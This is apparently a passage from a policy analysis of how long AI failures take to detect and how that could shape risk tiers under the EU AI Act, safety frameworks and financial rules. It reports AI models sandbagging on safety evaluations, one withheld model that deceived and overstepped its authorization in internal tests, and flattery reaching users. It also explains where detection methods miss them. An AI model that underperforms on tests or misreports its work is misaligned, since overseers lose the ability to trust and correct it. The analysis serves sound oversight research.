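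The operator could shorten the longer delay by switching tools or auditing more often. With either of two other tools, the investigator found the scepticism about regulation in 15 of 16 runs, which would cut the mean latency from 465 days to 17. Running the original audit every day would cut it to about 15.5 days, but somebody would have to check about 160 guesses for each successful run. Sheshadri and colleagues gave every model a hidden behaviour, so their results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a normal model.

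### Combining different tests

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how far a second kind of test can reduce a blind spot. They told models to be as cautious as possible during a safety test, which made the models look safer than they were. Some changed their behaviour on every question, and others only on certain questions.

The first detection method looks for an unlikely pattern of answers, such as failing easy questions but passing hard ones. The researchers set it to flag 10% of normal models by mistake. It needs no earlier results from the model under test:

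| Where the model was extra cautious | Caught by the answer pattern | Caught by either method |
|---|---|---|
| Certain questions | 90–97% | 94–97% |
| Every question | 35% | 94–97% |

A model that is more cautious on every question can look like an ordinary, safer model. Running the first method again would probably miss the same models, because their answers would hardly change. The second method compares a model's performance on 40 questions with that model's earlier results. By itself, it caught 84% of the models that were more cautious on every question.

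But the second method needs earlier results from when the model was behaving normally. If the model has behaved differently in tests since its first day, no such results exist, and the operator has only the first method, with its 35%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour only through instructions, and they say their experiments don't show whether the methods would catch a model trained to evade them.

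False alarms may also repeat. The 10% false alarm rate is a share of normal models, so a normal model with unusual answers would probably set off the same alarm at every audit. The operator would need another way to clear the model, or might start to ignore the alarm.

### Noticing new abilities late

Evaluators also try to detect when AI systems become capable of something dangerous. The onset is then the moment a new system passes an agreed capability threshold, even if it has not misbehaved. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated how a limited budget delays detection.

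Bova measured ability by how long a task takes a person, and set the threshold at about two weeks. The simulation ran from 2025 to 2030 with an evaluation every three months. In the data behind it, the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months, and a task that took a person twice as long cost about twice as much to run. Evaluators who ran short of money dropped the hardest tasks first.

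Bova then compared two ways of using the results. The usual method gives a model a weighted score for the tasks it completes, with harder tasks counting for more. When the evaluators dropped the hardest tasks, they often noticed late that a model had passed the threshold, and they were more likely to never notice as budgets got tighter. The other method fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths and estimates the length at which the rate falls to 50%. This method worked well even with a much smaller budget, because the curve could extend beyond the tasks that the evaluators had run.

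The comparison probably favours the second method. Bova generated the simulated results from the same type of curve that this method fits, with a fixed slope, although slopes in the real data varied considerably. The simulation also assumes that models do their best, so sandbagging could cause further delays with either method.

Bova calculates the median delay using only the runs in which detection happened, so a budget cut could make detection much less likely without lengthening the reported delay by much. The share of runs without detection therefore has to appear beside the median.

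Even a delay of a few months matters when abilities grow this quickly. If evaluators notice seven months late that a system has crossed the threshold, and the trend continues, the newest systems can already complete tasks twice as long as the threshold. If progress were faster, the same delay would leave evaluators further behind.

### Finding the problem before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work. Internal tests also found more deception than in its predecessor, including cases where it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, according to the Milwaukee Sun's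 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

The detection latency for the public was zero because the model never reached them. The flattering version of GPT-4o did reach users, in April 2025, when OpenAI had no release test for flattery.

A model can do harm before its public release if employees use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats use inside the company as a separate stage, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring. The detection latency of a problem should therefore be counted from when the model first misbehaves in internal use, not from its public launch.

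An audit just before release is most valuable for problems that are present from the first day. If the operator then audits every *T* days, the mean latency after release is *T* × (1/*q* − 1), counting problems caught before release as zero. Without the early audit, it is *T*/*q*:

| Chance that each audit finds the problem | First audit 30 days after release | First audit just before release |
|---|---|---|
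| 0.2 | 150 days | 120 days |
| 0.8 | 37.5 days | 7.5 days |

The early audit saves 30 days on average in both cases. The better audit would stop four in five problems from ever reaching users, while the weaker one would stop one in five. We can't tell from GPT-6.1 Astra which figure is closer to the truth for OpenAI's tests, because nobody knows how many problems those tests have missed in the models OpenAI released.

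## What AI rules count today and how each proposal would change a tier

Current AI rules mostly sort systems by their use or capabilities. Time matters in some rules, but mainly after someone has found a problem.

### How current rules assign tiers

The European Union's AI Act classifies uses of AI as prohibited, high-risk, transparency-risk or minimal-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is used for a listed purpose, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. According to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply to the listed uses from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2028.

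The benefits model would be high-risk at both agencies, although one would probably notice a payslip failure within days and the other only after weeks. A listed system can leave the tier if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but good monitoring is not among the grounds for leaving.

The Act's definition of risk, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), combines the probability of harm with its severity, as the medical-device standard does. Latency can therefore affect a risk estimate only by changing one of those two. When the European Commission considers adding a use to the list, it must also weigh how easily people can reverse the outcome. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also weigh the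 harm that the use has already caused, as shown, for example, by reports and documented allegations. Like other incident records, this evidence will tend to understate silent failures.

The Act has a separate tier for the most capable general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A provider can count those operations before release, and monitoring the model afterwards doesn't change the count.

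A code of practice explains how providers of these models can meet their duties. Providers that sign it estimate a model's risks, for example by combining an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. They also have to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that somebody circumvents or deactivates a safeguard, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A provider could account for latency by widening this margin if a safeguard could be off for months without anyone knowing, as Anthropic's weapons filters were. But Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave the margin out.

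The risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and doesn't assign tiers. Its supplement on generative AI calls for monitoring after deployment.

Anthropic and OpenAI set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, and a model that reaches one needs stricter safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that tests for these thresholds measure what a model can do, which is only part of the risk it poses. The frameworks also depend on evaluators promptly noticing when a model has crossed a threshold. Until they do, the model stays at the lower level of protection, so a model that sandbagged on the test could delay the stricter safeguards.

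### Deadlines that start with awareness

Both the Act and the code set deadlines for reporting serious incidents:

| Incident | AI Act (high-risk systems) | Code (most capable general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

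More serious incidents generally have shorter reporting deadlines, but no deadline limits the time before discovery. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the 15 days begin when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. If the payslip failure breaches fundamental-rights law and the agency discovers it after ten weeks, the report is due 85 days after onset. If discovery takes a year, a report filed 380 days after onset is still on time.

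The code's clock can start even later, because it runs from when a company learns that its model was involved. If a company heard about a cyberattack in March but discovered only in June that the attackers had used its model, its five days would begin in June.

The code asks companies for the start and end dates of an incident, or their best estimates, but does not list the date they discovered it. Adding that date would let regulators calculate the detection latency of every reported incident.

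A long delay can also make the start date harder to establish. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission is concerned that signs of what led to an incident may be lost or overwritten before the provider becomes aware of it. The Commission therefore wants providers to track such information before anything goes wrong.

The duration of harm can count when authorities decide whether it is serious enough to report. According to the law firm Freshfields, draft Commission guidance asks companies to consider how long environmental damage lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. But a latent fault does not qualify on its own, because the Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm. Anthropic found no case in which its missing filters had let an attacker get usable help, so a similar gap would not meet the definition however long it lasted.

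### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, checked whether such rules would catch real incidents. They designed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, drawing on AI law and rules from public health, finance and other fields. They then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available at the time, and varied the details to see when the result would change.

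Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code.

They worked less well for what Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions", continuing harms spread across many people with no clear start or end. Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule built for separate events has no good way to handle this, because it would either trigger constantly and become meaningless or never trigger and leave the harm unrecorded.

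The psychological harm reached escalation in the test only after the researchers grouped many small cases together. They attribute the escalation to the combined severity of the cases, but they also report that the harm didn't reach Level 4, the usual threshold, in any single category, so a different team might have decided against escalation.

Gomez and colleagues rejected detection latency as a criterion because they saw it as a "property of monitoring infrastructure, not the incident". That is a fair reason to leave it out of a decision about one known incident, but a weaker one for a tier, which determines how much monitoring a system needs. Their test also couldn't show how latency affects escalation, because it used ten incidents that people had already discovered.

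In one of the incidents, the delay came after detection. OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria led to no action because AI had not caused the attack, but if the allegation is correct, the people best placed to intervene were never warned.

### Tolerances in finance

Financial regulators also have rules about time, and some of these already apply to AI. *The AI Resilience Gap* describes how UK firms must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, the longest or most extensive disruption they could accept. They must then show that they could stay within it in a severe but plausible scenario.

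The EU's rules for digital resilience in finance also apply to AI. Gomez and colleagues list the rules' thresholds for a major incident, which include a duration of more than 24 hours, effects on more than 10% of users and losses above €100,000. A duration threshold can include the time before anyone notices a failure, so a failure can reach the threshold before it is detected.

Tolerances that count only outages miss silent failures, since a faulty model can keep answering every request.

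A tolerance based on the extent of harm avoids this problem, and an operator can convert it into a limit on latency. If harm builds up steadily:

*longest acceptable latency = (tolerable harm ÷ harm per week) − weeks needed to respond*

If the benefits agency decides that no failure should cause more than 200 wrong refusals, a failure that causes 40 a week reaches the limit after five weeks. The agency needs three weeks to diagnose and repair it, which leaves two weeks for detection. If the agency could switch the model off at once, it would have all five weeks to detect the failure. At 400 wrong refusals a week, the failure would reach the limit in half a week, so even instant detection would be too late if the response still took three weeks.

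Gomez and colleagues propose something similar for standing conditions. Companies would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously and report any unusual rise above the normal level, much as banks monitor fraud losses. This rule would catch an increase in psychological harm without triggering a permanent alarm. But it would treat whatever harm existed at the start as normal. Like a drift monitor, it would also miss a model that had been sandbagging since its first day.

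Agreeing on a normal level would also take time, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different kinds of psychological harm, and both have published one-off studies instead of continuous figures.

### Four systems under three rules

Four invented systems show how the proposals differ. All four have an occurrence rating of 4.

| System | Severity | Detection | Risk priority number (RPN) | Rank by RPN | Rank by severity |
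|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant that may sandbag | 9 | 10 | 360 | 1 | Joint 1 |
| Benefits model that drifts | 7 | 9 | 252 | 2 | 3 |
| Chatbot with a poor tone | 3 | 8 | 96 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent able to delete databases | 9 | 1 | 36 | 4 | Joint 1 |

RPN gives a chatbot with an irritating manner higher priority than an agent that can erase a company's records. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them would still rank the chatbot higher, by 15 to 14, so multiplication isn't the main cause of this ordering, though it is a poor way to combine ranks in general.

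The agent scores so low because everyone notices when a database disappears, even though they may not be able to recover the data. If the rating measured whether detection came in time to prevent harm, as the car industry's newer method does, the agent would rate 10 for detection and its RPN would rise to 360. Ranking by RPN would then give the same order as ranking by severity.

Ranking by severity alone puts the agent and the coding assistant together at the top, even though they need different safeguards. The agent needs restricted permissions and working backups, while the coding assistant needs audits that could reveal deliberate underperformance. The benefits model would also have the same rank at both agencies, so the first agency's slow detection would go unaddressed.

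Suppose a regulator ranked the systems by severity and added a latency limit of one day for a severity of 9 or 10, two weeks for 7 or 8, and three months for anything lower:

| System | Limit | Likely time to detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent able to delete databases | 1 day | Minutes | Complies, but the data is already gone |
| Coding assistant that may sandbag | 1 day | Unknown | Can't show that it complies |
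| Benefits model that drifts | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | Needs more checks |
| Chatbot with a poor tone | 3 months | A few weeks, through complaints | Complies |

The limit doesn't change the ranking, but it separates the two systems that tied for first place. Its effect is clearest for the benefits model. The first agency would have to re-read about 75 decisions a week instead of five to have a 95% chance of finding, within two weeks, a failure that affects 2% of decisions.

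For the database agent, a daily test of whether the operator can restore a backup would be more useful than a limit on how long it takes to notice deletions.

The EU AI Act would sort the four differently again. Only the benefits model would be high-risk in its ordinary use. The other three would be high-risk only if somebody used them for a listed purpose or as a safety component in a regulated product.

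### What operators gain from optimism

Each rule would also change how operators behave. Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that teams building AI systems have strong incentives to describe risks as manageable, because a higher rating may delay a launch or require spending on controls. Early guesses can also anchor later ones, so a team that first assumes it would notice a problem "within a day" may keep that estimate after the evidence has changed.

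If detectability counts in the score, the benefits agency could cut its RPN from 252 to 84 by claiming a detection rating of 3 instead of 9, which would rank its model below the chatbot. A latency limit gives the agency less to gain, because claiming one day earns no more than claiming two weeks, but the agency still has a reason to say it meets the limit. Ranking by severity removes any reward for exaggerating detection, but also any reward for improving it.

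Murphy and Matthews would replace broad guesses about likelihood and impact with 64 factors that an assessor can check. For example, a team would record whether it had tested for bias and what it found, instead of estimating how likely bias is. An assessor could assess detection latency the same way, by asking how many decisions people re-read each week and when the operator last planted a known error.

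A regulator could also check a latency claim against the failures that come to light. If an agency claims that it discovers failures after one week on average, and the claim is true, a failure has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going undiscovered for ten weeks, assuming the chance of discovery is the same at every moment. One such failure would therefore be strong evidence against the claim. If the agency had claimed four weeks, the chance would be about 8%, and the same failure would be only weak evidence.

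Reporting deadlines start when an operator becomes aware of an incident, so an operator that looks less carefully gets more time. Gomez and colleagues add that the early signs of most AI incidents are visible almost exclusively to developers, who have the least incentive to report them. They see this as an argument for mandatory reporting, but mandatory reporting does little unless it comes with a requirement to look for incidents.

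### Alarm fatigue, cost and privacy

A strict limit can also lead operators to install monitors that raise too many alarms. Suppose a failure causes two wrong refusals a week, and the agency's reviewers have time to examine 100 flagged decisions. A monitor that flags 90% of wrong refusals and 5% of correct decisions produces about 100 flags a week. The reviewers can examine nearly all of them, so they will usually find the failure in its first week.

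A more sensitive monitor might flag every wrong refusal but also 20% of correct decisions. The reviewers would then face about 400 flags and have time for only a quarter of them. They would have a 44% chance of finding the failure each week, and the average wait would rise to more than two weeks. These figures assume that the reviewers stay attentive. After months of nothing but false flags, they might dismiss the real ones too.

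Checking is most burdensome for small operators. If each re-reading takes 15 minutes, 75 a week take about 19 hours, roughly half of one person's working week. An agency with a tenth as many claims, 200 a week, would still need to re-read about 62 of them to have the same chance of finding a failure that affects 2% of decisions. That is nearly a third of its claims, compared with less than 4% at the larger agency. A regulator could give small agencies more time, but their claimants lose just as much from a wrong refusal.

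Monitoring also exposes personal information. Each time a case is re-read, another official sees somebody's earnings and family circumstances. To find out whether the model treats disabled claimants worse, the agency would need to know who is disabled. Ziosi and colleagues list unresolved privacy concerns among the problems with monitoring after deployment, which they also describe as largely voluntary and poorly standardised. A regulator that sets a shorter limit therefore also increases how much of this information officials will see.

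### When nobody knows the latency

A regulator also has to decide what to do when an operator can't estimate its system's detection latency. One option is to assume the worst and give every system with unknown latency a detection rating of 10. The operator could then improve the rating only by producing evidence, so it would no longer benefit from not knowing the latency.

If all four systems had a detectability rating of 10, their RPNs would be 360 for the coding assistant and the database agent, 280 for the benefits model and 120 for the chatbot. Ranking them by severity gives the same order, because a factor that is equal for every system can't affect the ranking. A worst-case rule therefore leaves detectability out of the comparison until somebody has measured it.

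Such a rule favours operators with a lot of data. Gomez and colleagues note that a reliable baseline requires sustained data collection and that private frontier developers hold most of the high-volume records. A new company might get the worst rating only because it has had too few users to measure anything. It could reduce that disadvantage by planting known errors before launch.

Assuming the worst about unknown latency is harsher when the rule sets a limit. If unknown latency counted as a breach, no company could sell the coding assistant, even though nobody has shown that it sandbags. A regulator could instead ask whether a use would still be acceptable if the assistant had underperformed since its first day, as aviation rules exempt designs that are safe enough with a hidden failure already present. A company might then let the assistant write code that other tools and people test thoroughly,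 but not rely on it as the only reviewer of security-critical software.
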